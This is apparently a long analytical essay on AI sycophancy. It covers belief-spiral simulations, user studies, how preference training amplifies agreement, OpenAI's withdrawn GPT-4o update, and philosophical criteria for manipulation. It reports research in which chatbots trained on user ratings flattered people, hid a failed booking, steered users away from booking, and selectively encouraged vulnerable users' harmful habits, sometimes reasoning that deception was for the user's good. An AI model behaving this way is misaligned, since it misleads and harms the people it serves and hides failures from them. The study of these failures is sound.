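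In the simulations, each fact points towards the truth with a chance of 0.6 and away from it with a chance of 0.4. A claim that points to danger therefore multiplies the odds of danger by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A user who starts at 50 per cent moves to 60 per cent after one such claim and to about 69 per cent after two. She reaches 99 per cent once she has heard 12 more claims for danger than for safety. The researchers call it a catastrophic delusional spiral if she becomes this confident in the falsehood within 100 rounds.

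The simulations covered 10,000 conversations for each of 11 values of π, the share of rounds in which the chatbot is sycophantic. An impartial chatbot almost never caused a catastrophic spiral. The rate was clearly higher when the chatbot was sycophantic in only a tenth of rounds, and it rose to one half when the chatbot was always sycophantic. An always-sycophantic chatbot's claims contain no information about vaccines, so the user's final belief depends on which opinion she happens to voice early on.

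The researchers also simulated a chatbot that made random claims, unconnected with the user's opinions. It caused fewer spirals, so invented claims alone don't explain the result. Sycophancy adds a feedback loop, because the user's opinion affects the chatbot's next claim, which in turn affects her next opinion. The sycophantic chatbot only supports what she has just said, without aiming to convince her of either conclusion, and her final belief emerges from the exchange.

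Restricting the chatbot to true claims helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. A factual sycophant can still choose which of the two facts to mention. If the user says vaccines are dangerous, it can find a true fact in her favour unless both facts point to safety, so she hears support for danger with a chance of 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. If she says vaccines are safe, she hears support for danger only when both facts point that way, with a chance of 0.4², or 0.16. When her confidence in danger is *p*, the chance that an always sycophantic chatbot's next fact supports danger is

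$$0.64p + 0.16(1-p) = 0.16 + 0.48p$$

When the user is 50 per cent confident in danger, the probability that the next fact supports the falsehood is 0.40, the same as with an impartial chatbot. Once her confidence passes about 71 per cent, the next fact is more likely to support the falsehood than the truth. She reaches that point after hearing three more facts for danger than for safety, which can easily happen by chance. An impartial chatbot would usually correct her after such a run, while a sycophantic one tends to prolong it.

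The researchers also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often, so she estimates the rate of sycophancy, π, together with the safety of vaccines. Catastrophic spirals became much less common, but they remained more frequent than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, the flattery was frequent enough for her to detect and discount it. A sycophantic chatbot that stuck to facts was more dangerous to this user than one that invented claims, probably because selective truths leave fewer signs of sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a known result in economics, in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate by choosing what evidence to produce, even when the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

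The model rests on the strong assumptions that there are only two possibilities, that the user knows how strongly each fact bears on them, that she voices her opinions in proportion to her confidence, and that the chatbot is her only source of information. Chandra and colleagues regard her as an upper limit on how well people could resist sycophancy, since she reasons perfectly. But real people can ask a doctor, read a newspaper or stop talking to the chatbot, so some may be safer than she is.

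The simulations also can't show how common delusional spirals are, because the researchers chose plausible settings and did not fit them to real conversations. For a rough value of π, they cite a finding that leading models are sycophantic 50 to 70 per cent of the time. That figure comes from SycEval, which measures whether models give in to rebuttals, so it is a poor guide to how often a chatbot selects flattering evidence. The simulations do establish that a person can end up confident of a falsehood without reasoning badly at any step. The first user's only mistake is to trust the chatbot's impartiality, and the informed user doesn't make that mistake.

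### What users notice and how they respond

Many people notice sycophancy. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. The simplest sign users noticed was praise at the start of an answer, regardless of the question's quality. Some users tested the chatbot by proposing a business idea they knew was bad. Others gave the same prompt to a rival model, or asked a question again from the opposite side to see whether the answer changed.

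Some users responded to sycophancy by writing standing instructions that told the chatbot to challenge faulty reasoning, and others learned to ask questions that didn't reveal the answer they hoped for. One person recommended asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas without first mentioning feeling ill after eating one. Others skipped over the compliments, switched chatbots or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. One user abandoned a project after realising that their confidence in it had come from flattery.

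Noticing sycophancy doesn't always protect people from it. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, and so did Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both continued to spiral. In the studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who detected sycophancy became more sceptical, while others accepted it. One participant said the chatbot was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

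Some Reddit users valued the affirmation, including people dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or a lack of support from others. Some said it had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10 per cent of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 9 per cent expressed serious concerns. These figures are very approximate because they come from counting words, and people who never noticed any flattery had little reason to post. The researchers conclude that removing affirmation entirely may be a mistake, although they also found users who had come to depend on it. Under Li and colleagues' third condition, comforting someone in distress isn't sycophantic if an honest adviser would have done the same.

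What people like can also differ from what helps them think within a single conversation. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on why people choose agreeable AI, describes an experiment in which Braden Hall and William Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot. The chatbot either validated their views, challenged them or was a popular model with its ordinary settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

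This behaviour may be fairly easy to change. Lee also reports a simulation at Georgia Tech in which an instruction not to simply agree reduced replies that went along with delusions by 73.8 per cent. But someone still has to choose that instruction, and participants in Hall and Hart's experiment preferred the chatbot that agreed with them.

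## How training on human feedback produces sycophancy and steering

When people prefer answers that agree with them, training a model on their ratings can teach it to agree habitually. The effect depends partly on who gives the ratings. Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions, and the model has no information about the raters, so their ratings can teach it only a general agreeableness. Users who rate their own conversations reveal a lot about themselves in those conversations, so training on their ratings can fit the model's behaviour to the particular people who reward it.

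### What raters prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence about raters in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences collected by Anthropic, on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features. The model's predictions were right about 71 per cent of the time, roughly as often as those of a large reward model trained on the same data.

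Other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs. This was one of the best predictors of their choices, but the effect was small, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues also tested 266 common misconceptions, comparing a persuasive answer that agreed with the user with one that corrected them. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. Some probably believed a well-written falsehood, as they weren't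 allowed to look anything up. They had no reason to feel flattered, because they weren't the users who had made the mistakes.

Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy, so it matters in which cases raters reward agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked this using three sets of preferences. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one.

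| Preferences | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the part of a user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public using the site | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user's claim was valid. This weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter people, although a model trained on many valid claims could still learn to agree more generally. The exception is Chatbot Arena, whose users strongly preferred agreement even when their moral or interpersonal claims were wrong.

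### How optimisation amplifies a small preference

A weak preference among raters can become much stronger in the trained model, because in the ideal case training weights each answer by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation.

Suppose a user states a false belief. Before this training, the model agrees 40 per cent of the time and corrects the user 60 per cent of the time. Agreeing answers have a reward of 1.0 and correcting answers 0.6. With β at 2, the new chance of agreement is

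$$\frac{0.4\,e^{2 \times 1.0}}{0.4\,e^{2 \times 1.0} + 0.6\,e^{2 \times 0.6}} = \frac{2.96}{2.96 + 1.99} \approx 0.60$$

Agreement rises from 40 to about 60 per cent. With β at 4, it would reach about 77 per cent, even though under the Bradley-Terry model a reward gap of 0.4 means raters prefer the agreeing answer only about 60 times in 100.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the starting model's answers that show the behaviour have a higher average value of *e* to the power β*r* than those that don't. The change is also smaller if the starting model almost always or almost never shows the behaviour. If the model in the example had started out agreeing 1 per cent of the time, the same rewards would have raised this to about 2 per cent.

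When optimisation is weak, a second theorem lets us predict whether sycophancy will increase by comparing the average rewards of agreeing answers and corrections. Stronger optimisation gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average. A third theorem gives a similar result for best-of-*N* sampling, in which the language model writes *N* answers and the one the reward model scores highest is used.

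Two further theorems trace the difference in rewards back to the raters' choices. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one matter. For each such pair, we take the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, then average over all pairs. When the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, agreeing answers get a higher average reward if and only if the average log-odds is positive. When the fit is imperfect, they still get a higher average reward if the average log-odds is positive and large enough compared with the error.

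Even if raters favour agreement in most comparisons, corrections can have the higher average reward, because a few corrections that raters find overwhelmingly better can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement. Suppose raters compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. They prefer it to nine of them 60 per cent of the time, but to the tenth, an excellent explanation, only 1 per cent of the time. The agreeing answer wins about 54 per cent of comparisons overall. Each of the nine slight preferences adds 0.41 to the total reward difference, but the strong preference for the tenth correction subtracts 4.60. The average difference is therefore slightly negative, which means the corrections have the higher average reward.

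Including users from both sides of a debate doesn't remove the bias. Raters might favour whichever answer agrees with the user, and the reward model would then learn to reward agreement whatever the user believes.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for this bias. Raters may find agreement more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake and choose the answer that matches their own belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions. The large preference on Chatbot Arena for agreement with invalid moral claims fits this conjecture, but the three sets of preferences differ in too many other ways to settle the matter.

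Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement, using many questions in which the user suggested something false. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. As *N* increased, best-of-*N* sampling made sycophancy more common on these questions and less common on the rest. Training on preferences can thus increase sycophancy on some questions while reducing it on others.

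The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. The final theorem gives the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement. In the worked example it is 0.4, which reduces the reward for agreeing answers from 1.0 to 0.6, the same as for answers that don't agree, so agreement stays at 40 per cent. The model trained with this penalty is the closest to the ordinarily trained model among all those that agree no more often than the starting model, so it should keep as much as possible of what else it learned in training.

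In practice, engineers would need a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them, including agreement by omission. Training against an imperfect detector could also teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses. A separate penalty for every question would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all questions. In earlier experiments, Papadatos and Freedman found that subtracting a signal of agreement from the reward reduces sycophancy. But Shapira and colleagues' remedy only stops sycophancy from increasing, so a model that already agrees with 40 per cent of false beliefs would continue to do so.

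### Sycophancy before preference training

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and that some forms of sycophancy then increased. Later studies examined models whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. These stages usually include pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (in which the model learns to imitate example answers) and preference training.

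Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three such models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, for three kinds of sycophancy: giving way on facts, echoing opinions, and validating the user in personal matters. In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score after fine-tuning was at least 92 per cent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Tülu 3's score for personal matters, for example, rose from 47.5 per cent after pretraining to 74.5 after fine-tuning, then fell slightly to 73.7 after preference training.

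OLMo 3 echoed users' opinions 11.7 percentage points more often after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. This was the largest late increase, and it did not involve training on preferences.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that different forms of factual sycophancy arise at different stages of training. They gave 13 versions of five model families multiple-choice questions, in some cases adding a claim such as "I think the answer is B". They read the probability of each option to see how far the claim moved a model even when its answer didn't change. A claim changes the answer only if it moves the model by more than its original answer's lead, so a model that rarely changes its answer may be just as open to influence as another, but more confident to begin with.

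Models with only pretraining already deferred to such claims, and a professor's claim moved them more than an unreliable stranger's. Later training mostly kept this order. But when a user objected to a model's answer by saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most pretrained models kept their answer. Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than its pretrained counterpart. The increase began at fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3, while in OLMo 2 it kept growing at each stage.

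The effect was stronger when the user named an alternative answer in a second message. The models with further training then switched to that wrong answer on 61 to 100 per cent of the questions they had originally got right. Several gave up confident answers almost as readily as uncertain ones, which suggests that they were complying with the user rather than treating the objection as evidence.

Preference training can still make a model much more sycophantic. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that OLMo 3 gave up correct answers under pressure 12 per cent of the time after fine-tuning and 32 per cent after preference training. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 percentage points for the same model, from 60.5 per cent. The tests probably explain much of the difference, because Yang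 and colleagues used increasingly strong rebuttals and the fine-tuned model already gave way to them most of the time, leaving less room for an increase.

Blank and colleagues also found an unexpected cause in OLMo 3's preference data. OLMo 3's developers used direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. For about half the pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model, because the developers assumed the larger model's answer would be better. But the large model was also 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give way under pressure. Training on these pairs alone raised OLMo 3's rate of doing so to 35 per cent, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 0.6 per cent.

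The preference pairs looked harmless. Only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. Removing the examples that seemed most responsible barely reduced the model's sycophancy. The tendency therefore appears to come from small effects across many examples, and the model could learn it without any rater preferring agreement.

AI models supplied or judged most of the preferences for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, so these studies reveal less about human raters than the phrase "preference training" might suggest. Yang and colleagues also point out that much of the fine-tuning data came from more advanced models that had already been through preference training. Human preferences could have shaped those models and then reached the smaller ones through the fine-tuning examples, so sycophancy that appears before a model's own preference training may still come partly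 from human feedback.

AI judges can introduce their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write instructions for grading answers on values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an AI judge following instructions that either emphasised or suppressed one of 20 values. Emphasising the value increased inappropriate agreement in all 20 cases, from an average of 36.9 to 39.9 per cent. But the researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to have this effect. When they chose 20 values at random, emphasising the value increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

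### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how users' ratings can upset a balance between several rewards. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

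Suppose, for example, that the main reward gives a correction 1.0 and an agreeing answer 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.2 and 1.0. If users' ratings count for 20 per cent of the total, the correction scores 0.84 and the agreeing answer 0.68, so training favours the correction. If they count for 40 per cent, the correction scores 0.68 and the agreeing answer 0.76, so training favours agreement even though neither the raters nor the users have changed their minds.

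Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' positive response. Users' preferences had helped to cause the problem, and they also made the update look like an improvement.

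By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release, even when users' ratings were good.

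The ratings came from users, but OpenAI's account mostly describes a model that became more agreeable to everyone. OpenAI added that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

### Learning to treat susceptible users differently

A model can adapt its behaviour to particular people only if it can tell them apart. Suppose 2 per cent of users give a chatbot a reward of 1.0 for encouraging a bad decision and 0.2 for honest advice, while everyone else does the reverse. The model initially encourages people 10 per cent of the time, and β is 5.

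| What the model can tell from the conversation | Encouragement for the 2 per cent | Encouragement for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Which group the user belongs to | 86% | 0.2% |

If the model can't distinguish the groups, the majority's ratings protect everyone, but if it can, it learns to encourage most of the users who reward encouragement. Across all users, encouragement still falls from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent, so a test that reported only the average would show an improvement.

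Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced this pattern experimentally in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training. AI models played the users and rated the chatbot with the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the newly trained version. In the first experiments, the chatbot could get good ratings from every user by behaving badly.

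| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user is tempted by a harmful habit and talks to a chatbot therapist | Supporting the temptation | To encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | To say that it had worked, or to steer the user away from booking |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
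| A user asks a political question | Sharing the user's view | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training, although nobody told the chatbot to lie or encourage harm. Its answers varied slightly at random, and training reinforced those that earned better ratings. In the booking case, it sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather. This goes beyond agreeableness, because the chatbot was discouraging the user from getting the ticket they wanted.

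In the therapy conversations, the researchers then had most users reward good advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users gave exploitable ratings, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while advising the others properly. The conversations described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the therapist, but the result also occurred without such an obvious label. The trained chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

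Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests but had little effect on the therapy conversations, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. The researchers had more success using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. But in the booking case, the chatbot sometimes replaced lies with subtler attempts to talk the user out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

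The researchers also let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering susceptible users. It nearly always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good, and it often expressed a willingness to deceive the user for that purpose. It is unclear how far such reasoning reflects the process that produces the answer.

The experiments trained a real chatbot and changed its behavior, but the users, their circumstances and their ratings were simulated. The results therefore show what this kind of training can produce when some ratings reward harm, but not how often real users give such ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their situations were unrealistic, particularly the one in which a harmful act reliably led to a good experience. They found similar results with larger models of up to 27 billion parameters. Training over longer conversations did not increase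 the harm because it was too unstable.

Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually can't adapt to an individual rater's weaknesses. The main exception is when raters hold the conversations themselves, because what they write reveals something about them. A model can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which training taught models to mislead human raters about factual and coding questions.

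Companies train chatbots on the reactions of real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta, aiming to increase engagement, developed 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators supplied the main reward by choosing the more engaging of two replies. Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, and used these predictions to select training examples. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch increased engagement, and one raised a measure of engagement depth by 19.4 per cent. Higher engagement doesn't show that the characters manipulated anyone or that users were better off.

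A chatbot can also fit its answers to someone who has never rated it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages that invited inappropriate agreement, sometimes preceded by a one-paragraph profile of their fictional writer. This profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference on average. The models received no further training in this experiment, so they must already have had a tendency to agree, which the profile could direct towards a particular person.

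Training on each individual's preferences could strengthen this effect. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that such systems might gradually shift users' preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions. Users' later ratings would reflect preferences the system had helped create.

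## Where the three criteria fail for systems trained on human feedback

Training on human feedback can produce two kinds of chatbot. An agreeable chatbot, trained on paid raters' choices, sides with whoever is talking to it. A ratings-trained chatbot learns from users' own reactions what gets a good rating from each kind of person, as the simulated therapist did. Real products may combine the two, but the criteria are easier to apply to each separately.

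Renzo, Herdova, and Deery and Nahmias developed their ideas for cases involving people or, occasionally, a goddess, and did not assess either chatbot. The verdicts below extend those ideas to new cases, and the philosophers might not accept them.

### Whose reasoning serves whose end

Suppose Amir has quarrelled with his sister and is inclined to think he owes her no apology. He asks an agreeable chatbot about it, and it tells him he set a healthy boundary. He then stops considering her side, which makes his reasoning worse. But the means criterion also requires that someone planned this effect for their own ends.

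It is hard to say who that would be. The model's training is over, so nothing Amir does during the conversation can raise its score. He gives no rating, and the company gains nothing if he refuses to apologise. Cohen's flatterer praised a woman because he needed her help. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) notes that communication researchers have long studied human flattery and ingratiation as strategies, and finds that AI sycophancy resembles them in some ways and differs in others.

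A chatbot could be seeking approval even when it gets no reward for it. A man whose parents rewarded flattery may still flatter people at forty, when it gets him nothing, and we could reasonably say that he is seeking approval. We would be more confident if he stopped whenever it began to annoy people. Some chatbots become more critical when users instruct them to, but a chatbot that simply followed instructions would do the same. A better test would be whether chatbots praise users less when the users show irritation at praise without asking for anything different.

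Even if the chatbot passed this test, we could conclude only that it aims to please. Amir's approval depends on how much he likes the answer, not on what he later decides about his sister. The answer has damaged his reasoning about the apology, but nobody is using that reasoning.

The raters' judgements, on the other hand, did affect the model's score. Carroll and colleagues discuss the observation that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong. This may be because an authoritative tone misled raters into approving wrong answers. If so, the raters' reasoning went wrong in a way that raised the model's score, which is much closer to what Renzo describes than anything in Amir's conversation. Tom Everitt and colleagues call it "feedback tampering" when an AI manipulates people into giving feedback that increases its reward without benefiting them. But a training procedure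 that reinforces whatever scores well can produce a misleading tone without any plan to deceive, just as harmless hoverflies evolved stripes that make birds mistake them for wasps.

The company also used the raters, since it needed their judgements to build its product. On Kleingeld's account, it did not use them merely as a means if it paid them for work they had freely agreed to and it would have accepted a refusal.

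In ordinary manipulation, the person whose reasoning serves the manipulator's end also acts on that reasoning. Iago needs Othello to draw the wrong conclusion, and Othello kills Desdemona because of it. With the agreeable chatbot, these are different people. A rater's judgement helped to shape the model, perhaps a year ago, but Amir, who uses it now, is the one who doesn't apologise.

Pepp and colleagues' condition, that a manipulative influence must be there partly because it tends to work, could connect the effect on the raters with the effect on Amir. As Graff (2025) quotes it in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, a tendency to work on others relevantly like the target can satisfy the condition. Amir is relevantly like the raters if an authoritative tone misleads them all in the same way. He is less like them in how validation affects him. A rater who preferred the answer about healthy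 boundaries was judging a stranger's quarrel and may have found the answer kind, whereas Amir took it as evidence that he was right. The effect that earned the reward would then differ from the effect that misled him.

The ratings-trained chatbot's users can also be its raters. If the company retrains its model every month on users' reactions, Amir's thumbs-up tonight may influence how the next version answers him. Users' mistakes can also earn the chatbot a good rating. In the booking experiments, users whom the chatbot had talked out of travelling had no reason to complain that its booking tool had failed.

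This fits Renzo's account, except possibly for the plan. We could predict this chatbot quite well by supposing that it wants good ratings and treats users' judgement as a way to get them. If successful prediction is enough for having aims, the chatbot manipulates its users. On a stricter view of intention it does not, even though a travel agent who treated customers the same way would be manipulating them.

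### Apologies that cancel out

The counterfactual-control criterion requires an act that the influencer could steer people towards or away from. Suppose 200 people have each quarrelled with a relative. Half are inclined to apologise and half are not, and the agreeable chatbot tells each person that their inclination is right. The figures in the table are invented.

| Initial leaning | People | Apologise if left alone | Apologise after validation |
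|---|---|---|---|
| Towards apologising | 100 | 70 | 85 |
| Against apologising | 100 | 30 | 15 |
| Everyone | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The share who apologise is half either way. But the chatbot has changed each person's chance of apologising by 15 percentage points, and at least 30 people act differently than they otherwise would have.

We can't calculate the chatbot's control because it doesn't try to steer everyone toward the same act, whether apologizing or not apologizing. If we vary the users' leanings instead, the chance of an apology differs by 0.70 between the two groups, compared with 0.40 if the chatbot had left them alone. People's acts therefore depend more on their own leanings after the conversation than they would have without it. The suggested repair of varying what the target wants would thus excuse a flatterer even more readily than it excused the honest doctor.

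Dahl's measure does detect the influence, because it compares people who talked to the chatbot with people who didn't. The chatbot's power over whether people apologise is 0.15 in one direction for people with one leaning and 0.15 in the opposite direction for people with the other. But a researcher has to know people's leanings to see this, because the two effects average to zero.

The average can also mislead when the groups differ in size. If 160 of the 200 people lean against apologising, validation reduces the number of apologies from 76 to 58. Someone who saw only these totals might suspect a deliberate effort to discourage apologies, although the chatbot treats each person as before.

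*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with a design much like this example. In it, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger or how much money to invest in a fund. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for a few minutes. One version of the chatbot had instructions meant to imitate ordinary products like ChatGPT. The other was also instructed to help participants feel confident in their leaning. The table compares people who talked to each version with people who decided alone, and the changes are in standard deviations.

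| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change among people leaning towards a higher choice | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Change among people leaning towards a lower choice | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Change in the gap between the groups | −0.22 | −0.03 |

The ordinary chatbot favoured people's leanings but still brought the two groups closer together. The more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect on the gap. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had expected sycophantic advice to push the groups apart.

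Conlon and Schwardmann think people learn something useful from the advice and discount the amount of flattery they are used to. Two of their findings support this. The ordinary chatbot made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer, and it narrowed the gap more among people who used AI at least weekly. The apology figures therefore show what would happen if validation had the effect many people fear, and are not a prediction. Quarrels may still be different. None of the thirty decisions concerned a personal conflict, and Cheng and colleagues, who studied conflicts, had no group that decided without AI.

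The experiment does show that opposite effects can cancel out in practice. If the two groups are equal in size, the ordinary chatbot's effects on them average almost exactly zero. Compared with the ordinary chatbot, the more sycophantic one produced the pattern in the apology example, raising the choices of people leaning towards a higher choice by about 0.10 standard deviations and lowering the others' by about 0.08. A study that reported only the average choice would have found almost no effect in either comparison.

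Someone could defend the criterion by arguing that the relevant act is approving of the chatbot's answers, or coming back the next day, rather than apologising. The chatbot gets everyone to do this, and perhaps it controls whether they do. If the company had wanted to drive people away, it could have trained an unpleasant chatbot and they would have left. This description fits the companion apps that pleaded with users not to say goodbye, since the pleading was likely to make them stay longer.

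It works less well for Amir, because an honest chatbot or a good bakery also gets people to come back. We could exclude both by requiring that the control depend on something other than good reasons. But the problem in Amir's case is that he now understands his quarrel less well, and this is a side effect of winning his approval, not the approval itself.

In this respect, Amir resembles the people in De Marco and Cyr's accidental-result cases, who do things their manipulators never planned. De Marco and Cyr consider whether the manipulator's influence could still excuse such an act to the extent that it resembles what the manipulator intended, as killing the wrong neighbour resembles killing the intended one. But they also imagine psychologists who want their target to bake a neighbour a pie and accidentally turn her into a murderer, where there is no such resemblance. Amir's refusal to apologise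 to his sister is also not much like approving of a chatbot's answer.

It is also uncertain how reliably sycophancy brings people back. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more eager to use the sycophantic model again, but those in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one and were, if anything, slightly less likely to choose it again. The ordinary chatbot was already fairly sycophantic, so users may like some validation without wanting more than that.

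The criterion works better for a ratings-trained chatbot that steers all users the same way. When the booking tool fails, the chatbot steers users away from travel because those who no longer want to travel give it good ratings. If training had rewarded patience instead, the chatbot might have persuaded the same users to wait and book later. We therefore find real control if we replace the influencer's aim with the training target.

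The simulated therapist, by contrast, encourages a user's harmful habit only if she seems likely to reward encouragement. If users like her began to reward honest advice, further training would teach the chatbot to give it. Herdova lists a one-way relationship among the marks of a tool, but this user's preferences help shape the chatbot's behaviour. The criterion therefore applies to the booking assistant but not to the therapist, although the same kind of training produced both.

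Yaffe's condition about keeping a person on course gives similar results. It can apply to machines, because Yaffe discusses a robotic tutor and, as De Marco and Cyr report, allows that something can track a person's responses to reasons without having intentions. A chatbot that produced a new objection each time a traveller insisted on booking would meet the condition. The agreeable chatbot would not, because it would probably also agree with Amir if he began to suspect that he had been unfair to his sister.

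### The user as the source of the act

Under the external-cause criterion, the chatbot manipulates Amir only if the source of his act lies outside him. In the apology example, someone who knew each person's leaning could predict the acts of 70 in 100 people if they were left alone, and 85 in 100 after validation. People's final decisions would predict their acts even better. By Deery and Nahmias's test, each person is therefore the source of their own act.

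The more a chatbot flatters its users, the better their leanings predict what they do, and the more clearly they count as the sources of their own acts under this criterion. Anyone who thinks flattery distorts people's judgement should find this result perverse.

The chatbot's training, rather than people's own leanings, explains why 85 in 100 of them follow their inclination when only 70 would have done so alone. The two parts of Deery and Nahmias's test, reliability and stability, point to different causes here. Amir's leaning has the more reliable link to his act, because changing it would affect whether he apologises more than changing the chatbot's training would. But the training has a more stable link to the general pattern, in which people become surer of whatever they already thought, because that link holds for many different users and quarrels. The training determines that the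 chatbot will tell Amir he is right, and Amir determines which view it endorses, much as the crime boss ordered a murder and left the details to the assassin.

A defender of the test could object that this compares the causes of two different effects, Amir's refusal to apologise and a tendency among users in general. The test is supposed to compare causes of the same event, so Amir remains the source of his refusal. This is a fair reading of Deery and Nahmias, but it means that the criterion ignores the chatbot's most distinctive effect, which is the tendency among users.

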